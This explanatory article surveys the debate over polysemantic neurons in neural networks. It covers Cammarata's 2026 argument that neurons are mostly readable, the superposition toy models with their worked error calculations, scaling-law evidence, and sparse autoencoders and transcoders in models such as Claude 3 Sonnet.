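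The cat-and-car neuron became the usual example for explaining the problem to newcomers, as in the popular 2023 post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Polysemantic neurons also discouraged researchers from working on neurons at all. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes them as a roadblock for the original project, and many researchers turned to units learned by a second network.

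### The V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026), Nick Cammarata, one of the article's authors, argues that he and his colleagues misread their main examples. He labels the informal essay a working hypothesis. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. The company would benefit if he were right, but the essay also retracts some of his own best-known work.

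In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata recalls that he had seen the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might show. He decided that the neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows from the ears to the chin, and the front of a car can have a similar outline.

The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* points out that if a neuron detected sleekness, other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, should also activate it. It reports that researchers had run such tests and found that only cats and cars did. Cammarata's proposal does better. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it,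 but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

These cases make it unlikely that the neuron responds only to an arbitrary pair of objects, but they don't quite show that "V shape" fully describes what it responds to. The cat legs on the original list aren't obviously V-shaped. The generated images also contained whiskers and shiny metal, though a pure shape detector should respond to a V whatever it is made of. Perhaps the neuron responds more strongly to the kinds of V that were common in its training photographs. The tests for curve detectors could distinguish these possibilities, since a V detector should respond to a plain drawn V and its incoming weights should form a V.

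Cammarata thinks the original mistake was to describe neurons with nouns. When a neuron puzzles him, he asks how he would describe it without groups of nouns. This led him to more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a particular pose, whether the object is a car or a dog. In a passage quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he says he now thinks of neurons more as "control flow", which in a computer program determines which instructions run next. He thinks neurons often serve to let some information into a region of the network and keep other information out.

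Cammarata also takes back the car circuit as an example of superposition. If the network had stored "car" as a pattern across dog neurons, some later neuron should combine those neurons in the right proportions to recover it. Cammarata says that no later neuron does this, that he never saw another such circuit, and that as far as he knows nobody has published one. The pose neurons suggest a simpler explanation, because a neuron that detects a pose in both dogs and cars would naturally take input from a car detector. The car circuit was an important example, but the evidence for superposition in other networks doesn't depend on it.

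### Five reasons why a neuron can look polysemantic

Cammarata thinks the label "polysemantic" often reflects the lack of a good explanation so far more than a property of the neuron. thezvi reproduces his list of five possible reasons a neuron might seem polysemantic. The researcher's tools may be too weak, or the explanation drawn from them may be poor. The network may have learned badly because of its design or training data. The neuron may have branched out from one pattern to related ones. Or the network may really have packed unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time, which is superposition.

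Cammarata's work illustrates the first two. He describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to do unrelated things. On inspection, it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. If he is right, the cat-and-car neuron has been poorly explained.

Another neuron, in a frontier language model, responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to random-looking strings in web addresses. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But the strings were in Base64, which encodes data in a limited set of characters ("project" becomes "cHJvamVjdA=="). When he decoded them, he found words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also led to "pr".

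This is more convincing than the V shape in one respect, because Cammarata already had the description "pr" when he decoded the strings, and they could easily have contained something else. With the V shape, he looked at the images first and then found a description to fit them. But this is still one neuron, and he chose to write about it.

Cammarata's main example of bad learning is InceptionV1. When researchers first studied its last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames architectural problems that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the network with ordinary design improvements from later years, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the retrained network's last layer are easy to interpret.

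That result alone doesn't rule out superposition in the original, because a better design might have removed it. So Cammarata also retrained the old design and followed its least readable neurons through training. He found that they had come to respond to too many things, but that the additions were related and made sense.

A third experiment addresses superposition more directly. According to the theory, networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron because they run out of neurons, so a smaller network should have stranger mixtures. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that neurons in the small ones became coarser instead of stranger, with one car neuron covering many kinds of car. This is probably his best evidence, although it depends on his judgement of what counts as readable. An image classifier also has far fewer things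 to represent than a language model, so it may never run short of neurons as the theory requires.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the polysemanticity that remains in language models to the fourth reason on his list, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron detects one pattern early in training, then comes to detect a related pattern, and may later extend to patterns related to that one. His example is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

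The text around "diy" tends to resemble the text around "do it yourself", so a neuron that helps predict what follows one could help predict what follows the other. Training changes weights by small amounts, and extending a neuron that is already useful may take less change than building a new one. But a researcher who saw only the finished neuron, responding to "Riyadh" in one text and "do it yourself" in another, would probably call it polysemantic. The examples might not include "diy", which connects the two.

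Both theories allow a neuron to have several triggers, but they give different reasons why those triggers share a neuron. Under superposition, they can share one mainly because they rarely occur at the same time. Many other groupings would have worked almost as well, so the grouping reveals little about what the network has learned. Under recursive generalization, each trigger is related to an earlier one, and researchers can learn something from that connection.

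Researchers can test the difference by saving copies of a network during training and checking the order in which triggers appear. The "iy" neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself". If the two ends of a chain appeared first and the middle later or never, the theory would be wrong about that neuron. Such checks matter because people can connect almost any two things after the fact with a chain of associations. Cammarata first described the idea in a little-noticed part of a 2021 article on image networks, before he had watched neurons develop. He says he has since watched them develop, and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

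He thinks networks group similar things together nearly everywhere. He doesn't rule out superposition, but he thinks any exceptions are too rare to get in the way of studying neurons directly.

### Why larger networks might be easier to read

Cammarata argues that larger models are easier to understand because they learn narrower neurons, which each respond to fewer things. If a network had only five neurons for 50 kinds of car, each might cover ten kinds, and a researcher would have to work out what those ten have in common. With 50 neurons, each could cover just one. In language models, the narrow neurons can be very specific. Thezvi quotes an example from the essay, a neuron that tracks the righteous feeling of having bought something cheap that works better than the expensive alternative.

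We would expect this if networks group things by similarity, because the number of neurons would then determine how fine the groups are. The prediction from superposition is less definite. A larger network has more room for features but may also learn more of them, so the crowding could stay about the same.

Describing every neuron in a large network takes a lot of work, much of which Cammarata expects AI agents to do. He also compares the work to a crossword, in which every answer makes the remaining ones easier. A researcher who knows what a neuron's strongest inputs mean can narrow down what the neuron responds to, then check that against the later neurons that use it. Olah and colleagues used the same kind of evidence when they examined the curve detectors' connections to earlier and later neurons. Cammarata even suggests that explaining a whole network could be easier than explaining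 only the parts that matter most for safety.

Working out a neuron's meaning from its neighbours is easiest when most of them have one meaning, because each connection then has one likely interpretation instead of 25. If 90% of inputs were readable, a neuron with 20 strong inputs would have about 18 readable ones on average, which would usually be enough to work with. All 20 would be readable in only about 12% of cases, assuming that the inputs are independent. However, a plausible but mistaken description of one neuron could mislead whoever works on the next.

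### The audits

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their neurons for each token.

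A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The distinction is unnecessary for a ReLU neuron, whose activation is never below zero. Qwen3 and many other recent models use a different design, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, g and u:

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU is close to zero when g is strongly negative and close to g when g is strongly positive. The first factor therefore works as a gate, and when the gate is open, the sign of u decides the sign of the activation. With g = 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and about −5.7 if u is −2. The two cases push the residual stream in opposite directions, so it is reasonable to read them separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, also distinguishes a neuron's positive and negative extremes.

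Counting poles makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 10% of poles lack a single main job, then between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole. And a neuron that responds to one topic with positive values and an unrelated topic with negative values counts as two successes, even though it would be polysemantic by the older definition.

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with AI tools, studied a random sample of 500 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model, and found that about 70% each had one main meaning. Judging whether a neuron has one main meaning introduces more uncertainty than the sampling, which has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

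| Audit | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons whose written explanation predicted their activations well | 1.7% |
| Cammarata, GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Cammarata, Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | roughly 90% |

Cammarata also started the 2023 project, and people have compared its 1.7% with his new figures, but thezvi objects that the 1.7% and the 90% measure different things. A neuron can have one main function even if no short explanation accurately predicts its activation from word to word. The two newer figures also don't show that larger models are more readable, because one counts neurons and the other counts poles, and the models differ in much more than size.

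The criteria were also flexible. Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on the layer, on how many weak activations are included, and on what counts as one thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are the same. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. In small sets that he examined more closely, looking only at strong activations, Cammarata estimates that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. This differs from having one main job, because a neuron with three related jobs would pass.

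He included an overall number partly because early readers felt lost without one, and he advises against taking it too precisely. Critics such as Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, think his idea of a single meaning is too loose. In a network with 3.8 million neurons, and so 7.6 million poles, even a remainder of 2–4% would be about 150,000 to 300,000 poles that nobody understands.

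### How firmly Cammarata holds each claim

Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that the essay separates observations from proposed explanations and from more speculative expectations. Cammarata summarizes his argument in four steps. First, networks follow one learning principle, so nothing prevents ordinary scientific study of their neurons. Second, with modern models and tools, this study goes better than most people expect. Third, it gets easier as explanations accumulate. Fourth, it might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term. He marks only the fourth step "highly speculative".

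The first step is a bold claim because it covers networks in general, while Cammarata's most detailed evidence for it comes from a single image model and its retrained versions. The audits are mainly evidence about the second step, and they could be roughly right even if superposition were common among the neurons that remain unexplained. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

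Some support has come from outside Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This fits Cammarata's suggestion that a neuron can have a consistent effect even when the inputs that activate it seem unrelated, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

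## The view that features are directions shared by many neurons

Researchers who expect superposition to be common argue that a language model could use far more features than it has neurons, and that most features are rarely relevant. For example, few words refer to Martin Luther King or belong to a description of music. If two features almost never occur together, a network can represent both with the same neurons, and they will seldom interfere with each other. Each feature would then be a direction spread over many neurons, and a neuron would respond to unrelated things because it contributes to many directions.

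Researchers had suspected something like this for years before *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. These networks are artificial, but they have an advantage over large models because the team had made up the features and so knew what there was to find.

### Compressing a list and rebuilding it

Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. A feature's number is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then rebuild it:

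h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column Wᵢ for each feature, which is the feature's direction in the smaller space. The vector h is the sum of the active features' columns, each multiplied by its feature's value xᵢ. Multiplying h by Wᵀ then estimates each feature's value by measuring how far h extends along that feature's direction.

The table of numbers WᵀW therefore describes how much each feature contributes to each estimate. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the columns of W, close to 1 for a feature the network stores and 0 for one it ignores. The entry for features i and j is the overlap Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which determines how much one feature leaks into the estimate of the other. Elhage and colleagues call this leakage interference. The constants b then shift each estimate up or down before the ReLU.

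Training minimises the squared error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. It stands for the fact that some features help a real network's predictions more than others.

Without the ReLU, the best solution is to store the m most important features at right angles and drop the rest, because any overlap, positive or negative, increases the loss at least as much as storing an extra feature reduces it. The ReLU sets negative estimates to zero, so a negative overlap does no harm as long as only one feature is active.

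### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature active 10% of the time, the five directions formed a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees. Suppose every direction has length 1 and only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1. The five estimates before the ReLU are the cosines of the angles:

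1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The ReLU removes the two negative numbers, which leaves false readings of 0.31 for the two neighbours of feature 1.

A negative b can remove those too. Setting it to −0.31 brings the neighbours down to zero, but it also lowers the estimate for feature 1 from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by making all the directions longer. With a squared length of 1.45 and b = −0.45, feature 1 comes out at 1 and its neighbours at 0, but a feature with a value of 0.5 comes out at 0.28, and any value below 0.31 comes out at 0. A milder setting lets a little interference through but gives a lower error on average. The table gives the squared error, summed over all five outputs, when exactly one of five equally important features is active.

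| Arrangement in two dimensions | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Two features at right angles, three ignored | 0.200 |
| Two pairs of opposite directions, one feature ignored | 0.067 |
| Pentagon, squared length 1, b = 0 | 0.064 |
| Pentagon, squared length 1.45, b = −0.45 | 0.032 |
| Pentagon, squared length 1.25, b = −0.25 | 0.018 |

The trained networks found the same remedy. They combined a slightly negative b with an adjustment to the lengths.

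These errors apply when features occur one at a time. If each of the five features is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then 95.1% of inputs have no active feature, 4.8% have exactly one, and about 0.1% have two or more. Of the inputs with at least one active feature, about 2% have more than one.

A collision can produce an output that consists mainly of a feature absent from the input. Suppose features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, both have a value of 1. With directions of length 1 and no bias, each gets an estimate of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.31 from each, so its estimate is 0.62. With the settings in the last row of the table, only feature 2 is left in the output. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example of the same kind of mistake, in which a network that stores "dog" and "heart" reads the two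 together as "apple".

### Why rare features favour packing

The trade-off is easiest to calculate with two equally important features and one dimension. The network can store feature 1 and ignore feature 2, or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. Each feature is active with probability p.

If the network ignores feature 2, the best it can do is always output that feature's average value, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. If it packs both features into the one dimension, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected squared error is p²/3.

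When each feature is active 1% of the time (p = 1%), ignoring one gives an error of about 0.0033, while packing the two together gives about 0.000033, a hundred times less. When the features are always active, packing gives an error of 0.333 and ignoring one gives only 0.083. The errors are equal when each feature is active about 57% of the time. As features become rarer, the error from ignoring one falls roughly in proportion to p, but the error from packing falls in proportion to p², because the features interfere only when both are active at once.

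The five-feature networks followed the same pattern. When features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was active 20% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 10% it stored all five. Elhage and colleagues found that such changes are abrupt and depend on a feature's importance as well as its rarity.

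Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions. The features formed small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, and each group had its own few dimensions. The researchers suspect that this tidy geometry is at least partly specific to their toy model.

The mathematics of high-dimensional spaces gives a more general reason to expect superposition in large networks. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Mathematicians who study compressed sensing have also shown that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a much shorter list if most of the original numbers are zero. Hinton and colleagues' efficient code depended on the same condition.

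### What would follow for large models

If large models store features this way, readable features exist, but single neurons are mostly the wrong place to look for them. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a network as a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron. Researchers would have to recover the larger network's features before they could read them. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions.

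Elhage and colleagues use the same picture to tentatively define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* connects the definition with a much more ambitious claim, that a large enough catalogue of features would describe a model completely. The toy model doesn't support that claim. Its only task is to store features and reproduce them, so features are bound to describe it completely. A language model could store thousands of features in superposition and still do a lot of computation that no list of features describes.

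The pentagon is also limited as a model of neurons, because the two numbers in h don't pass through a function f of their own. Rotating the pentagon therefore changes nothing, and in this respect h is more like the residual stream than an MLP layer. Other toy networks in the same study did develop neurons, some with one meaning and some with several. Some of these networks could also calculate absolute values with their features in superposition, which shows that networks can use superposition for calculation as well as storage.

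*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues for distinguishing superposition from polysemantic neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, "in French" along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and "a recipe" along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition. Superposition does imply polysemantic neurons, because a layer that represents more features than it has neurons can't have a separate neuron for each one.

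Superposition would make the weights harder to read as well. In the pentagon, the weight from feature 1 to its neighbour, feature 2, is 0.31. This weight is a side effect of storing the two features close together, and the bias exists partly to cancel it, but someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that the network uses feature 1 as evidence for feature 2. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining what a model did on one example to describing its circuits in general.

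### The evidence from real models

The hypothesis combines two claims, and the evidence for them differs. The first is that networks represent features as directions. The sentiment and emotion directions in transformers support this, as does older work on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. In a famous example, taking the list for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives something close to the list for "queen". But a network could represent features this way and still have room for all of them at right angles.

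The other claim, called superposition, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Polysemantic neurons are indirect evidence for it. Widespread superposition would produce a result like the 1.7% in OpenAI's 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL, but so would poor explanations.

As language models get larger, their prediction error falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, asked whether superposition could explain the shape of this curve.

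They started with a version of the toy model that had 10,240 features, some more common than others, and between 8 and 1,024 dimensions. By changing a training setting that shrinks or lengthens the feature directions, they could make the network store only the most common features or all of them. When it stored only the most common, the error came from the features it left out, so how the error changed with the number of dimensions depended on how common those features were. When it stored all of them, the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, so doubling the number of dimensions, m, roughly halved it. This held for three quite different patterns of feature frequency and failed only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

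The explanation is geometric. If k directions of length 1 share m dimensions, their average squared overlap can't be lower than

(k − m) / (m(k − 1))

For the pentagon this minimum is 3/8, and the pentagon reaches it exactly. When k is much larger than m, the minimum is close to 1/m. The squared error from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so it also shrinks roughly as 1/m.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They looked at the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by multiplying its final residual stream by that token's row. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and rows as their directions. They made three observations:

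- No row had a length near zero, so the models represent every token, although the vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens is far larger than the number of dimensions.
- The average squared overlap between rows, after rescaling them to length 1, was roughly 1/m. The data were too noisy for Liu and colleagues to fit a line.
- On four collections of text, the part of the prediction error that depends on model size fell in proportion to m to the power −0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, imply an exponent of 0.88.

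The overlap measurements show that the rows are well spread out, but not that training packed them especially efficiently. Random directions in m dimensions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Some overlap is unavoidable because a model's designers choose both the vocabulary and the number of dimensions, and 50,000 rows can't all be at right angles to each other in a few thousand dimensions. The model can't avoid this by ignoring most tokens, because it has to predict them.

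The exponent is more interesting, since the prediction error didn't have to fall at that rate. However, larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues left the transformer layers out of their toy model. To explain the exponent, they have to assume that the error from those layers shrinks at about the same rate. They also mention an earlier theory in which the error falls as 1/m because a wider network averages out the noise of many parts doing the same job, though they think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. An exponent near 1 therefore fits superposition but could have other causes.

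### Why the output layer doesn't settle the dispute about neurons

Even if Liu and colleagues are right about the output layer, their result is weak evidence about whether single MLP neurons are readable. The example network from earlier has 3.8 million MLP neurons and a residual stream of 10,000 numbers. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, each would still add its result to the stream along its own direction, and 3.8 million directions have to overlap in 10,000 dimensions. The residual stream would therefore have a lot of superposition even though no neuron was polysemantic.

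So the most optimistic version of Cammarata's view is compatible with strong superposition among token vectors. The two sides disagree about the neurons' activations, where there is much more room and where f gives each neuron a special status. Evidence about this disagreement has to come from the neurons.

### Related or unrelated triggers

Researchers could test superposition against recursive generalization by watching neurons develop during training. They could also take neurons with several triggers in a trained network and check whether the triggers are related. If superposition is correct, most of the triggers should be unrelated.

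Elhage and colleagues made the prediction more precise by also training toy models on features that always or never occur together. Features that never occurred together ended up in opposite directions along the same line, where they can't interfere. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was enough room. Superposition therefore depends on how often two features are active at the same time, which is not the same as whether they are related.

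| Two features that are | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| Related | Recursive generalization could group them, superposition would tend to separate them | Both theories allow them to share a neuron |
| Unrelated | Neither theory gives a reason to group them | Superposition would group them, recursive generalization would not |

Many of the examples in the debate belong in the top right cell. "Diy" and "do it yourself" are related, but writers rarely use both together. Finding them on one neuron fits recursive generalization, but it is also consistent with superposition. Examples in the bottom right cell are more useful. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in image models that respond to both "poetry" and "dice", which would be evidence for superposition if nobody can find a connection between the two. Examples in the top left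 cell would help too. Fur and ears usually appear together in pictures of animals, so a network with enough room should keep them apart if it arranges its features to avoid interference.

When the toy networks had too little room, features that occurred together moved side by side, and if they were also fairly common, they merged into a single direction representing both. This weakens one of Cammarata's better arguments, that neurons in smaller image networks became coarser instead of stranger. The toy model can also produce coarser features when room runs out, at least for features that tend to occur together.

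Finding the same combinations of features in several networks wouldn't rule out superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that even arbitrary groupings needn't differ from one training run to the next, because which features rarely occur together depends on the data, and the data stays the same.

The test also needs a way to decide which triggers count as related. Inspecting neurons one by one is unlikely to settle this, since several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to Neel Nanda. Judges could instead rate how related pairs of triggers are, without knowing which pairs come from the same neuron and which from different neurons in the same layer. If they rated same-neuron pairs as no more related than the others, that would favour superposition, while much higher ratings would favour recursive generalization, especially for triggers that are no less likely than others to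 occur together.

Such a study would have to include weak activations. A feature spread evenly over 100 neurons has a weight of only 0.1 on each. A neuron might have a weight of 0.9 on one feature and 0.1 on each of 50 others, all equally common. If features occurred one at a time and no bias cut off the small values, the other 50 would account for about 98% of the times the neuron was active. But its strongest activations would nearly all come from the one feature, so a researcher who looked only at those would describe the neuron as having a single meaning. Nanda has a similar worry about combinations of neurons. In an example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Accurate labels for the two neurons would not reveal the plan.

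## Learned dictionaries of features

Researchers could find the sentiment direction because they already knew which texts to compare. But nobody has a list of everything else a language model represents. If its features are directions shared by many neurons, researchers have to find those directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. Since 2023 they have mostly done this with sparse autoencoders.

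### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x, such as the residual stream at one token, and rebuilds it in two steps. The encoder computes F numbers from x, where F is usually much larger than the length of x. The decoder multiplies each number by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The directions d₁ … d_F are the dictionary. Each direction dᵢ and its activation fᵢ form a learned feature. Researchers hope that each learned feature matches a property the network represents, but the formula does not guarantee this.

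Training adjusts all the weights of the autoencoder to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_F)

The first term, the reconstruction loss, measures how far the rebuilt list is from the original. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the same kind of L1 penalty that pushed the 2017 probe towards using a few neurons. Each direction has a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the activations small and the directions long.

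The pentagon from the toy model shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary contains all five of its directions, and only feature 1 is active in the input, with a value of 1. The autoencoder can rebuild this input from d₁ alone, at a value of 1, or from the two neighbouring directions, at a value of 1.62 each. The reconstruction loss is zero in both cases, but the activations add up to 1 in the first and 3.24 in the second, so the penalty favours the first, which is the correct answer.

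The penalty also makes activations slightly too small. If the input is exactly d₁, the best activation is 1 − λ/2 instead of 1, because shrinking it by that amount reduces the penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. Many newer autoencoders, called TopK autoencoders, avoid this by keeping only the k largest activations and setting the rest to zero.

The autoencoder doesn't label its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used two other language models to write and test labels. GPT-4 suggested a label for a feature based on five text fragments that strongly activated it. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the feature's activations on ten other fragments, half of them chosen at random. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The labels for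 the first five features in one dictionary scored from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for one about the number 5.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia models of 70 million and 410 million weights. In the early layers, their learned features scored much better than the residual stream's own coordinates or the directions found by standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly disappeared by the last one. The dictionaries also lost information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, the smaller model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly the difference between guessing among 25 equally likely tokens and among 40.

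In the same year, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The team at Anthropic had first tried to train models with readable neurons by allowing very few to be active at once. This didn't work, and they give an example of why. Suppose four equally common situations each call for a different next token, and the model has one on/off neuron. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to two situations, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though a single neuron leaves no room for superposition.

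So they left the model unchanged and trained autoencoders on 8 billion lists of its activations. The dictionary they studied most had 4,096 features. Of these, 168 never became active in 100 million examples and another 292 almost never did, which left 3,636 features for 512 neurons.

One of the researchers rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings covered weak as well as strong activations. On a scale where anything above 8 was quite readable, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it.

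This seems to contradict Cammarata's audits, but he expects neurons in small networks to be coarse, and a layer of 512 neurons is tiny. The ratings also covered only 162 features and neurons, but they support the concern that audits based on strong activations make neurons look cleaner than they are.

One of the features responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the feature and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron is equivalent to this feature. Its direction has a weight of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity matches it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature would have been almost impossible to find by studying neurons one at a time.

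To measure how much the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones. The model's prediction error rose 21% as much as it did when they set the activations to zero, so by this measure the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 features, 256 for every neuron, recovered 94.5%.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then tested the method on a large commercial model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. Each used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many features were "dead", meaning they stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens.

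| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. It also responded to images of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text. In an experiment known as "Golden Gate Claude", which labindex's *scaling monosemanticity* summarises, researchers steered the model by holding the feature at a fixed value, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. As with the sentiment neuron, the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature in ordinary text.

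### From activations to computation

A sparse autoencoder describes only the numbers at one point in a network. A transcoder is a variant that also describes how the network computed them. It takes the numbers that enter an MLP layer and predicts the numbers that leave it, using a sparse set of learned features. Researchers can then replace the layer with the transcoder and use its weights to calculate how strongly a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one.

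Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this idea to draw attribution graphs. Each graph shows the features that were active on a single prompt, with arrows for how much each contributed to later features and to the model's answer. Because a transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces, the graph explains the original model only as far as the approximation holds. The explanation also depends on whether the learned features are the right parts to connect.

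### Features that split

Bricken and colleagues optimistically conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited size would contain. A smaller dictionary would contain a coarser version of that set.

Their evidence was that features split as the dictionary grew. The dictionary with 512 features had one for the Base64 encoding, and the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of these responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The researchers did not understand the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. If features always split like this, a small dictionary would be a useful summary of a larger one, much as "vehicle" summarises "car" and "bus".

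Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the conjecture on eight dictionaries for GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and two for Google's Gemma 2. They moved features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and adding the feature duplicated it. Cosine similarity predicted the outcome fairly well, with features usually helping if their similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

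By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were new compared with the dictionary half its size. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary had no similar feature. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features, as well as being coarse.

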